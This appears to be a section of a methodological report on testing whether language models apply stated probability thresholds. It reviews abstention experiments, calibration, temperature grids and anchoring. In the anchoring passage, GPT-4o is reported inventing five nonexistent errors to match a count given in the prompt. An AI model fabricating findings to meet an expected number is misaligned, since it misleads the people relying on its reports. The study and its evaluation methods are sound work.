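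A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1 on this measure, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model can score 0.22 or less even if it switches at the right thresholds, if it does so gradually, so Moon also estimated each model's effective thresholds.

For the final version of OLMo 3, stated thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 produced effective thresholds of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68, which rose with the stated ones but far too little. For the final version of Tulu 3, the effective threshold fell from 0.11 to 0.05 as the stated one rose. The Tulu 3 values are rough because they lie below the lowest probability Moon supplied, but they show that the model nearly always chose to answer.

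When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice as an abstract problem, the checkpoints' average score rose to 0.182, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.513. Some models can evidently compare two numbers but do so less reliably when the prompt includes their own answer. Tulu 3's choices depended about equally on its own assessment of the answer and on the supplied probability, so that assessment may have partly overridden the probability. OLMo 3's choices depended almost entirely on the supplied probability, so its low score more likely reflects a failure to apply the threshold.

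Models that did well on this test did not always follow the threshold elsewhere. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. When they had to decide whether to give their own answers without being told a probability, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 increased their abstention rates by only about 3 percentage points.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

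The three experiments differ on how much models respond to a threshold, but none found a model that reliably complied with it. GPT-4o responded strongly, yet it abstained on nearly half the questions at a threshold where it should have answered them all. The models in the other two experiments hardly responded to the threshold.

That still leaves the question of why GPT-4o's abstention rose with the threshold when most other models' did not. The experiments differed in several ways at once:

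| Experiment | Form of the threshold | How to abstain | When the model gave its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | a penalty, from which the model had to derive the threshold | write "ABSTAIN" instead of an answer | with its answer |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | a required confidence in per cent | reply "5" instead of 1 to 4 | privately, before deciding |
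| Moon | a required probability and a matching credit for abstaining | any form, or "I abstain" with the added line | in a separate request |

Model size explains only part of the difference. In each of the three model families Moon compared, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. For example, the score was 0.15 for Qwen3-8B and 0.46 for Qwen3-14B. But the larger models' decisions about their own answers changed almost as little with the threshold as the smaller models' did.

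DeepSeek's models are stronger evidence that size isn't decisive. Of the four models the DeepMind team tested, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters came closest to giving its own confidence and the stated threshold equal weight. Wang and colleagues found little change in abstention with the closely related DeepSeek V3.2, whether or not it reasoned before answering. The two experiments used different questions and prompts, so this comparison can't identify the cause, but it suggests that the set-up matters a great deal.

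The question format is a plausible cause. In the DeepMind experiment, the model could abstain by choosing another number from a list, which was as easy as answering. The prompt also stated the required confidence and what to do above and below it. Abstaining led to advice from an all-knowing model, which may have seemed more useful than giving up. By contrast, a model facing a penalty of 10 had to recognise that the penalty implied a threshold, calculate it and then decide to write no answer.

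Asking for confidence before the decision may also help, but the evidence is mixed. The models in the DeepMind experiment had to estimate their confidence first, but GPT-4o could reply only with a single number, so it is unclear whether it made a separate estimate. Wang and colleagues got explicit confidence figures and still saw little effect on decisions. An earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which Moon reviews, found that frontier models chose better when researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This suggests that models need to make the comparison as a separate step, in addition to reporting a confidence figure.

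### Rewarding abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) combined several of these elements in one prompt. They asked the model for a confidence score with each answer and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They also told it that a correct answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile if the probability *p* of being correct satisfies *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, so the implied threshold is 0.70.

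Whenever a model abstained, a second request made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a correct answer or a wrong one. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known subjects. The last column applies the announced payoffs to the reported rates.

| Method | Coverage | Share of given answers that were wrong | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
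| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Most confident answers only, at the same coverage | 56% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| Never answering | 0% | none given | 0.40 |

The I-CALM prompt made GPT-5 mini better at choosing which questions to answer. The model withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right. But the answers it gave were correct only 64.5% of the time, below the 70% the payoffs required, and it would have earned more by never answering. The model earned the most when it was simply told it could say "I don't know", although it then withheld more than half of its correct answers. Zong and colleagues consider that too cautious, and a user who wants as many correct answers as possible might agree.

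When allowed to abstain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%. As in Moon's experiment, the models differed widely in how often they abstained, even though they were given no threshold.

Averaged over these three models, the I-CALM prompt scored 28.7% better than the best alternative with the same coverage on a measure of how well abstentions targeted wrong answers. The announced payoff for abstaining was the most effective part of the prompt. To reconcile this with the flat results in the other experiments, Moon suggests that models may respond to whether abstaining earns a reward but only weakly to the reward's size.

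### Frontier models

The small models in Moon's main tests are a poor guide to the strongest commercial models. The best evidence on those comes from the 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, whose results Moon reproduces. Kalai and colleagues tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions with the same basic rule. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike Moon's checkpoints.

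The table gives their average points per question, on the scale that penalizes wrong answers and gives nothing for abstaining.

| Model | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

At both thresholds, every model would have scored better by never answering. Gemini 3 Pro scored close to zero at 0.75 but had the worst score at 0.90, so the ranking at one threshold does little to predict the ranking at another. Overconfidence alone could explain these losses.

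Developers have since replaced all four models. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may follow a stated threshold better, but that needs testing, because higher accuracy would raise their scores even if they ignored the threshold.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the final version of OLMo 3 to follow a stated threshold. The training examples used 2,276 trivia questions at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90. For each question, the model learned to answer if its estimated accuracy was above the threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

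The trained model did not generalise properly to thresholds it had not seen. It answered 31% of questions at 0.50, the threshold used in training, but only 17% at 0.30, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.30, 27% at 0.50 and 5% at 0.75. It failed the check on individual cases on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version.

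Even this improvement depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the four-threshold version answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. The model had apparently learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt. The same training on two thresholds worked better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at the unfamiliar threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question. But Moon trained that model only once, so it's unclear whether the gain is repeatable.

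### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a program applies the threshold, the model doesn't have to follow an instruction about it. In Moon's version, the model first answers every question. In a separate request, the program asks the model whether its answer is correct and records the probability the model assigns to "True". This raw score can be badly off, so Moon recalibrated it on questions with known answers. The procedure replaces each raw score with the share of answers at about that score that were correct, and never maps a higher raw score to a lower probability. The program gives the answer only if the recalibrated probability is above *t*.

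This guarantees that raising the threshold never increases coverage or turns an abstention into an answer, because each question has one stored score. But it can't guarantee that enough of the answers given are correct.

The table compares the average gains over the 12 checkpoints from the external threshold and from the prompt that included the "I abstain" line. Gains are relative to never answering, on the scale that gives credit for abstaining. The last column shows the gain from answering exactly the questions the model gets right.

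| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external threshold | Gain, "I abstain" line | Gain, external threshold | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.50. At 0.75, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and at 0.90, both methods did about as well as never answering. The advantage at 0.50 probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods answered the same number.

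These results depended on recalibration. With raw scores, the external threshold at 0.75 scored 0.100 lower than never answering. The comparison also favoured the external threshold, because Moon calibrated it on questions from the same collections as the test questions.

#### When the calibration comes from other questions

Moon then calibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions and did worse than never answering. It also scored 0.071 below the "I abstain" line, which needs no calibration.

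For example, suppose answers with a raw score of 0.95 are correct 80% of the time on familiar trivia but only 60% of the time on obscure subjects. A program calibrated on the trivia assigns all of these answers an 80% chance of being correct, so it gives them when the threshold is 0.75. On obscure questions, the expected score for each one is 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60 points. The program still applies its threshold perfectly, and coverage still falls as the threshold rises, so neither of the checks that work without an answer key would reveal the problem.

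Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the program too cautious instead, which was much less harmful. The program still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.50 and roughly matched it at 0.75.

Calibration also requires enough questions with known answers. For the final version of OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the external threshold lost 0.042 points per question when calibrated on 100 labelled questions and gained 0.023 with 200. Using all 2,540 raised the gain only to 0.036. An accounts department doing the same would need perhaps a few hundred past invoice sets whose true status it knew. These would have to resemble the sets it wants to assess, and the department would have to recalibrate if its suppliers or the methods of fraud changed.

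## Varying thresholds and sampling settings together

If a model refers the invoices only after the threshold rises, it may have misread the instruction, or its support may have varied between runs. Repeating the request at several thresholds and temperatures can distinguish these explanations, because it shows how much the support varies by chance and how the conclusions respond to the threshold.

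### Setting up the test

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the evidence, the rest of the instruction and the model version.
2. Choose the thresholds and sampling settings, and write them down before the first run.
3. Run every combination of threshold and setting the same number of times.
4. Extract the conclusion from each reply by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Report the result for every combination, including failed runs.

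Fixing the model version is difficult on a hosted service because one name can refer to different versions over time. Rao and Callison-Burch sent their requests to "jev-latest" and did not log which version of Jev, the decision model, replied in their main runs. They did log the version in a separate set of 2,250 repeat requests, all of which went to version 1.13.0.

The thresholds should be defensible for the decision at hand. The accounts department might include 0.50, above which fraud is more likely than not, and 0.80, which follows from a review costing a fifth as much as a wrong conclusion. The sampling settings should include the one the department uses in practice. A tester who chooses the thresholds or settings after seeing the results can easily pick values at which the conclusion happens to hold.

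Skipping combinations to save money can make the results impossible to interpret. *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026), a self-published analysis of two older models, arose from this problem. An initial study had found that GPT-4o's choices in sorting insurance claims followed expected utility less closely as the temperature rose. A second study, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a set of gambles, did not find the same decline. Since both the model and the task had changed, either could have been responsible. Running the two missing combinations suggested that the difference was mainly due to the model. GPT-4o showed the decline on both tasks, with a probability of at least 98%, while the evidence of a decline for Claude was weak on one task and almost absent on the other. The comparison between the models was less certain, and the analysis was exploratory because the extra combinations were not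 planned in advance.

According to the same work, equal temperatures do not produce equal randomness in different models. A tester should therefore compare temperatures within a model, and not assume that a temperature of 0.7 is an equally severe test for two models.

The order of the runs matters too. If all the runs at 0.70 take place on Monday and all those at 0.75 on Tuesday, an unannounced change to the service between the two days will look like an effect of the threshold. Running the combinations in mixed order throughout the test avoids this.

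The extraction rule has to cover replies that contain no usable conclusion, because dropping them without saying so could make a model look steadier than it is. Testing one case at four thresholds and two temperatures, with twenty runs of each combination, takes 160 runs. The counts fit in a table with eight cells, so there is little reason to publish only an average.

### How it differs from multiverse analysis

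In a similar design called multiverse analysis, statisticians list the defensible choices in a data analysis, such as which outliers to exclude, then run the analysis under every combination and report all the results. The need for this became clear when researchers gave several teams the same data. In one such study, described by Cui and Alexander (2026) in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

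In a multiverse analysis, every option is a legitimate alternative and may change the result in either direction, so disagreement may only mean that the data don't settle the question. In the test described here, there is a definite expectation for each setting, so a result that departs from it can reveal an error. The test also needs repeated runs because a language model, unlike an ordinary regression, may not give the same answer each time.

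In both designs, the share of combinations that support a conclusion depends on which combinations the tester includes, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. With support of 0.72, the model should refer the invoices at five of the six thresholds from 0.50 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. If the tester adds 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the share falls to five of ten, although the evidence is the same.

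### An invented grid

Suppose the model's support for fraud averages 0.72 at both a high and a low temperature, but varies more from run to run at the high one. If the values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, a model that applies the threshold *t* correctly refers the invoices in a share of runs equal to

Φ((0.72 − *t*) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.06 at the high temperature and 0.02 at the low one, the shares are:

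| Threshold | Runs that refer, high temperature | Runs that refer, low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.65 | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.70 | 63% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.80 | 9% | under 1% |

Lowering the temperature raises the share of referrals at a threshold of 0.70 and reduces it at 0.75, because the support is less scattered around 0.72. Someone who tested only one threshold might wrongly conclude that a low temperature makes the model more ready to suspect fraud (at 0.70) or less ready (at 0.75). At both temperatures, most runs refer at 0.70 and most do not at 0.75, so the majority conclusion passes the test.

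Individual runs can still appear to break the rule. If the tester makes one run at each of these two thresholds, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | High temperature | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Refers at 0.70 but not at 0.75 | 44% | 79% |
| Same conclusion at both | 45% | 20% |
| Refers at 0.75 but not at 0.70 | 11% | 1% |

At the high temperature, one pair in nine reverses in the wrong direction, although this model never misapplies a threshold. The tester should therefore compare the share of runs that end in referral at each threshold. If a model's support doesn't depend on the threshold, its true share can't be higher at a threshold of 0.75 than at 0.70. The measured share will still be higher by chance in about 8% of tests with five runs per combination and about 1% with twenty.

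The grid also helps check whether temperature changes the model's typical assessment or only its scatter. If only the scatter changes, the threshold at which half of the runs result in a referral should be the same at every temperature, here 0.72. If that threshold moved to 0.78 at the low temperature, the typical assessment would have changed too. Something similar happened in the invented case with three possible openings.

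### Four patterns and their causes

The next table gives invented results for four models, each run twenty times per threshold at one temperature. Each number is the count of runs in which the model referred the invoices.

| Pattern | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One switch in the right direction | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips near the threshold | 20 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
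| Reversal in the wrong direction | 20 | 6 | 13 | 0 |

If nothing changes at any threshold or temperature, more runs won't show whether the model is ignoring the threshold, but weakening the evidence may.

A single switch is the best result when the support lies within the tested range. The tester can report that the conclusion changes between 0.70 and 0.75 at both temperatures, so whoever uses the conclusion knows which standard it meets. Counting the switch against the model would be misleading, since a model that still referred the invoices at a threshold of 0.90 with support of 0.72 would be doing worse.

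When the conclusion flips between runs near the threshold, it depends on chance at that standard. At 0.70, the third model refers the invoices in 13 runs and declines in 7. The department would do best to treat the case as close and have a person review it. Lowering the temperature would reduce the flips without adding evidence about the supplier.

If a reversal in the wrong direction persists over many runs, it needs an explanation. If the model's reported support stays around 0.72 while referrals rise, the model is misapplying the threshold. If the support rises too, the model may be examining the invoices more closely, or the number in the instruction may be influencing its estimate.

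#### Flips near 0.5 in a rubric-judging study

Rao and Callison-Burch found the third pattern when they repeated Jev's judgements in September 2026. The model checked students' chemistry answers against a list of criteria. It gave a probability that each criterion was met, and a fixed rule counted the criterion as met if the probability was 0.5 or more. Over five passes through 819 pairs of an answer and a criterion, about 3% changed verdict at least once. For each of these pairs, the average probability over the five passes was within 0.1 of the threshold.

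As in the medical test of Jev, the probabilities varied much more than the verdicts. Depending on how the question was asked, only 4% to 36% of the pairs had exactly the same probability in all five passes.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because a pair can change verdict only if its probability falls on both sides of 0.5, which tends to put its average near 0.5. The experiment also showed that Jev's probabilities did not move far between passes. If one pass had given 0.95 and another 0.45, the verdict would have flipped on a pair whose average was well away from the threshold. The finding supports using the margin to predict which conclusions may change when the run is repeated, at least for a model that returns a probability directly.

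This result may not carry over to models that write an analysis before giving a verdict. In a smaller check, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accepts only a temperature of 1, judged each of 82 pairs from other collections twice and changed its verdict on 11. Luna returned no probabilities, so there is no way to tell whether those 11 were close cases. Most of the criteria also had three to five possible ratings instead of two, which leaves more room for disagreement.

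### Separating the number from its wording

Changing the threshold in an instruction usually requires changing only a digit or two, but testers often change other words too. Replacing "refer if fraud is more likely than not" with "refer only if you are at least 90% sure" raises the threshold but also makes the tone sterner. The model might respond to "only" or "sure" without using the number.

A control for this keeps the threshold and changes the wording. These three instructions all set it at 0.70:

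- "Refer the invoices if the probability of fraud is at least 70%."
- "Do not refer the invoices if the probability that they are honest is above 30%."
- "A correct referral earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 7, and not referring scores zero."

Under the last instruction, the expected score of a referral is 3*p* − 7(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.70. A model that follows the threshold should refer equally often under all three wordings, apart from chance. The tester then repeats each wording at 0.75, changing the numbers to match, and compares the effect of the threshold with the effect of the wording. If the threshold changes the share of referrals by 32 percentage points and the wording changes it by 3, the model is probably using the number. If the wording changes it by 40, the tester can learn little about the threshold's effect from one wording. In Moon's experiment,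 for example, a line offering the reply "I abstain" had a larger effect than the threshold.

The wordings must be equivalent. "Clear and convincing evidence" is not a valid substitute for "at least 70%", because the model may take the phrase to mean 60% or 80%. Rao and Callison-Burch avoided this problem by leaving the threshold out of the question. They gave Jev the same criterion on its own and inside a longer instruction that defined "true" and "false", and applied a 0.5 cutoff to the probability each time. Any difference between the two sets of verdicts would have to come from the wording or from ordinary variation between runs.

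### Checking for anchoring

A number in a prompt can also shift the model's estimate towards that number, as a high asking price can raise a buyer's estimate of a house's value. Psychologists call this anchoring.

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested how much stating an error count in the prompt affects what models report. Six models had to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. The prompts were otherwise identical, so a model that relied on the text alone would have reported the same number both times.

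For the two GPT and two Claude models, the reported number rose by 3.3 to 3.7 errors on average, almost the full difference of four between the prompts. For the two Gemini models, it changed by only about 0.2. They reported too few errors whichever prompt they received, so the smaller change doesn't mean they were more accurate.

Some models invented findings to reach the stated number. GPT-4o found one of the four errors in a passage when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it repeated that error and added five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. For an accounts department, the equivalent would be a list of warning signs invented to meet the threshold.

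Yang does not claim to know why the models did this. They may have been anchored by the number, copied it, or obeyed what they took to be an instruction. A threshold may influence a model less than Yang's prompts did, because the prompts stated the supposed answer, while a threshold contains no information about the invoices. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changed when they raised the penalty for errors, but a penalty of 10 isn't on the same scale as a probability, so it gives the model no obvious figure to copy.

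To check for anchoring, the tester can ask for the support with no threshold in the prompt, then ask again at each threshold. Another prompt can include an irrelevant number, such as "This is file 90 of the week". If the support rises from 0.72 to 0.80 because of this number, the model's estimates are too easily swayed for a threshold test to be very informative.

A tester who looks only at conclusions can miss anchoring. Suppose the stated threshold pulls the support halfway towards itself. At a threshold of 0.80, the average support rises from 0.72 to 0.76, which is still too low for a referral. At 0.60, it falls to 0.66, which is still high enough. The majority conclusion still changes at a threshold of 0.72, but every margin between support and threshold is half as wide, so chance affects the conclusion more often. At the high temperature in the invented grid, the share of runs that refer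 at 0.80 would rise from 9% to 25%. More sampling randomness could produce much the same conclusions, and a tester could distinguish the two causes only by checking the reported support.

### Rescoring saved outputs

With an external threshold, filling the grid takes far fewer samples, because the same forty saved scores, twenty from each temperature, can be used for every threshold. The prompt contains no threshold, so neither the threshold's wording nor anchoring on it can affect the scores. Raising the threshold also can't increase the number of referrals, so if the count rises, the program that counts them has a mistake.

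Because rescoring takes little compute, it is also tempting to try many thresholds and report the best, which can overstate a system's accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch measured this effect by replaying saved verdicts at different confidence thresholds, in a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. On a set of health conversations, the best threshold in hindsight put the system 2.0 percentage points ahead of the most accurate single model. When they chose the threshold on half of the replies and tested it on the other half, the average advantage was 1.5 points. On a set of short dialogues, choosing the threshold this way reduced the advantage from 1.3 points to 0.8.

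### One data analysis, 480 attempts

Cui and Alexander ran one of the more thorough tests of sampling settings on a realistic task. They varied temperature but not a decision threshold, whereas Moon's main tests varied the threshold and used greedy decoding. Their experiment still reveals a source of disagreement that the invented grid leaves out.

The task was to analyse 3,718 appointments to public bodies in New Brunswick, Canada, between 2013 and 2024. A model had to write a program that combined twelve yearly files, identified reappointments and calculated the reappointment rate for each organisation and year. The program then had to estimate whether that rate was related to the number of appointments, and draw a chart. The instructions left some details open, as a manager might when giving work to a junior analyst.

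Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each attempted this at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with the whole task given either in a single prompt or in a sequence of five. Each of the 48 configurations ran ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

#### Clusters of estimates

The conclusion in this task is whether the relationship is statistically significant, which by convention means that the t-statistic (the estimated slope divided by its standard error) is above about 2 or below about −2. Most runs gave a t-statistic near zero, as did an analysis by a person, and so indicated no significant relationship. With five prompts, no run's t-statistic reached 2 or −2. With a single prompt, a few runs produced values that could have led to the opposite conclusion. Even at temperature zero, some estimates pointed to different conclusions.

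The slopes varied more than the conclusions and sometimes differed in sign. They also fell into distinct clusters. Cui and Alexander attribute the differences mainly to data preparation, where the programs differed in ways the instructions did not specify.

One such choice was the order of the records. The model had to sort the appointments and mark a record as a reappointment if the same person had already appeared in the same post and organisation. Suppose two records have the same person, post, organisation and year, but the original data mark only one as a reappointment. The total is one reappointment if the unmarked record comes first, but two if it comes second, because it is then marked as well. Programs that broke ties differently therefore counted different records as first appointments.

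Missing data had a similar effect. About 56 appointments, or 1.5% of the records, did not name an organisation. One program might drop them, while another might group them as one extra organisation. The regression used one data point per organisation and year, roughly 200 in all, so grouping them could add up to twelve points. Some programs also left out whole files or read the years differently.

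Checking the output's format would not have caught any of this, because nearly all the files had the right columns and plausible values. Agreement with the human analysis was lowest at the steps that identified and counted reappointments, and higher at the regression that followed. Cui and Alexander do not call every difference an error, since another competent analyst might also have made different choices.

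#### What clusters do to the grid

When runs form clusters, support doesn't vary smoothly around an average. Suppose that in 60% of runs the model treats the change of bank details as unexplained and puts the support for fraud at 0.80, while in the other 40% it accepts a letter in the file as an explanation and puts the support at 0.60. The average is again 0.72, but no run gives that figure. At any threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.80, the model refers the invoices in 60% of runs.

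A model that ignored the threshold and used its own cut-off could produce the same unchanging 60%. The tester can distinguish the two explanations by plotting the support from each run. Two groups of values suggest that the model is interpreting the evidence in two ways, and reading a few replies from each group should show where the interpretations differ.

The random seed can determine which of several defensible analyses the model carries out, so this kind of disagreement isn't pure noise. Lowering the temperature may hide the problem by making the model run the same analysis almost every time. It is better to settle the choice in the instruction, for example by stating how to treat records without an organisation. If there is no right answer, the tester can run the whole grid under each option, which is multiverse analysis in the proper sense.

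#### Where temperature was not varied cleanly

The design called for running every model at four temperatures, but three of the six models did not fit it. GPT-5-mini doesn't accept a temperature setting, so all 80 of its runs used the default of 1. That leaves 42 distinct configurations out of 48. GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when its built-in reasoning is switched off. Gemini Pro 3's reasoning can't be switched off, so Cui and Alexander gave it a minimal reasoning allowance.

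Temperature and reasoning are therefore confounded in any comparison between these models. A tester can still compare temperatures within GPT-5.2, but can't tell whether the model itself or its setup makes it steadier than Claude Opus 4.6.

Failed runs also left gaps. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with the single prompt but none with the five prompts, because its program always looked for a file in the wrong place at the second step. GPT-5-mini completed the regression in 33 of its 40 attempts with five prompts. Agreement among the completed runs doesn't show what the missing runs would have found, so the number of usable runs should appear beside every result, as it does in Cui and Alexander's chart of the estimates.

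### Thresholds in the evaluator's scoring

Researchers sometimes report that their findings are robust to the choice of threshold after varying only the pass marks they used for scoring, which the models never saw. This tests whether a published ranking depends on the scoring, but not how a model responds to a stricter standard.

In *Perception or Prejudice* (May 2026), Kang, Yan and colleagues had 27 models rate people's personalities from short videos, explain the ratings and answer questions about the behaviour that supported them. A model succeeded on a video if it passed all three parts. The standard pass marks were half of the ratings correct, 7 out of 10 for the explanation and half of the questions correct. The researchers then tried three pass marks for each part and ranked the models again under each of the 27 combinations.

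In every combination, the ranking had a correlation of between 0.925 and 1 with the standard ranking. Yet the top three commercial and top three open models stayed the same in only 21 of the 27 combinations. All six exceptions required a score of at least 8 out of 10 for the explanation. At that threshold, the best success rate fell from about a third of the videos to about 5%, so the leading models differed little. A high correlation over 27 models, many of them far apart in performance, can hide changes among the few that a buyer would consider.

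The sweep's 27 combinations also contain at most 18 different tests, because two of the three pass marks for the ratings (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) are equivalent. Each model rated five traits, so 0.5 and 0.6 both require at least three correct ratings. Thresholds for repeated votes can also be equivalent. With ten runs, for example, 0.71 and 0.79 both require at least eight votes.

Varying one threshold at a time can miss the effect of relaxing several together. Oh (2026), in *Position*, measures how often the model with the better average score on a benchmark fails at least one of three tests of real superiority: a large enough lead, wins on most tasks, and a lead that remains when some of the tasks are removed. On one widely used benchmark, the failure rate stayed above 30% when Oh relaxed any one of the three thresholds. But a comparison that fails two tests still counts as a failure after one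 of them becomes easier. Relaxing all three together could therefore lower the rate much further, and measuring that drop would require a full grid of threshold settings.

Changing an evaluator's threshold can also have a predictable effect on the results. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, call a correct judgement about a clinical trial a blind guess if the evidence the model cites overlaps too little with the evidence experts chose. They set the required overlap at 0.8 and report blind guesses in 32% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Raising the required overlap could only increase these rates. Their rate of reasoning failures, the share of wrong judgements among cases with enough overlap, could rise or fall, because a new threshold also changes which cases count.

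## Why a stable conclusion can still be wrong

Even if the accounts department runs the whole grid and the model refers the invoices every time, the conclusion can still be wrong. If the department infers from this agreement that the conclusion is probably right, it assumes that a mistaken model would give different answers from run to run, so that each matching run adds evidence. It also assumes that the runs reached the conclusion for the same reasons, and that those reasons came from the invoices. Experiments on tasks with an answer key give reason to doubt each assumption.

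### Repeated runs are not independent witnesses

If five auditors examine the invoices separately, and each is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, their agreement is strong evidence. All five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. A unanimous verdict is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently, but five runs of one model share the same training, prompt and file. If the model has learned to treat every new bank account as a sign of fraud, it will probably do so in all five runs. At the extreme, if a model never changes its conclusion between runs and is right on 80% of cases, adding more runs leaves its accuracy at 80%.

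Most models fall between these extremes. Suppose a model's usual conclusion is right on a share *a* of cases. All its runs agree on a share *c* of the cases it gets right and on a share *w* of the cases it gets wrong. Then

P(right | all runs agree) = *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

Agreement makes the conclusion more likely to be right only if *c* is larger than *w*. Lowering the temperature tends to push both towards 1, which brings the probability that the conclusion is right back to *a*. At temperature zero, a model can repeat a conclusion that it would reject in most sampled runs.

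*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) measured how much error extra runs could remove. Each scenario contained evidence about which of three states was true. Dixon generated the evidence from known probabilities and could therefore calculate the correct probability of each state exactly. To estimate those probabilities, Dixon took the probabilities that two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, assigned to a fixed set of answers and corrected them with a formula fitted on other scenarios.

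Over five repeats of 100 new scenarios, variation between repeats accounted for 1.8% of the squared error with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7% with GPT-4o-mini. The rest of the error was the same in every repeat, so averaging more runs would not remove it. Deterministic settings kept the variation small, and its share of the error would probably be larger at a higher temperature.

### Three models and a table of genes

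The gene-selection experiment in *When Stability Fails* compares stable conclusions with a fixed reference at several evidence thresholds. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received the same table of genes, which gave an adjusted p-value for each gene and the size of the difference in its activity between lung tumours and the lymph nodes that drain them. Selecting only genes with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05 is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%, so a higher cut-off is more lenient.

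Each model did each task ten times at temperature zero. Overlap is the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either, so identical lists score 1 and lists with no genes in common score 0.

| Task | Reference selection | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: at most 0.05 | no genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Relaxed: above 0.05 and up to 0.10 | 35 genes | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
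| Borderline: best 20 of 127 genes | the 20 lowest adjusted p-values | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Borderline: overlap between a model's own runs | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the borderline task, each of the three models gave the same list every time, but only Gemini's list matched the reference. Because all three models were equally stable, stability alone could not identify the matching list.

The borderline task is weaker evidence of error than it looks, however, because the models were prompted to weigh both the size of the difference and the adjusted p-value, while the reference ranks genes by p-value alone. GPT-5.2's overlap of 0.14 means five of its twenty genes were in the reference list. The other fifteen may have been reasonable choices if their activity differed more strongly.

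The relaxed task is a fairer test because its rule is exact. The paper's results describe the rule as values up to 0.10, while the prompt asks for values above 0.05 and up to 0.10. No gene had a value of 0.05 or less, so both versions select the same 35 genes. Repeated replies were typically identical here too, but the published overlap figures imply that GPT-5.2 returned about 46 genes, 26 of them correct. Gemini returned all 35 correct genes and about 90 others, roughly what it would have returned with a cut-off of 0.15.

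Gemini would also have passed a directional test, because its selection grew from no genes to more than 120 when the standard became more lenient. But a spreadsheet filter would have selected only 35 genes under the more lenient standard.

Claude's results need more caution. Claude scored zero on the strict task because it selected genes when it should have selected none, although the paper summarises this as a failure to recover genes. In a separate ranking task, it listed 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. The same results would be likely if the table had not reached Claude intact, a possibility the paper does not discuss. Whatever the cause, the ten matching runs in the borderline task did not reveal a problem.

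With one data set and a temperature of zero, the experiment can show that stable errors happen but not how common they are.

### When agreement does predict accuracy

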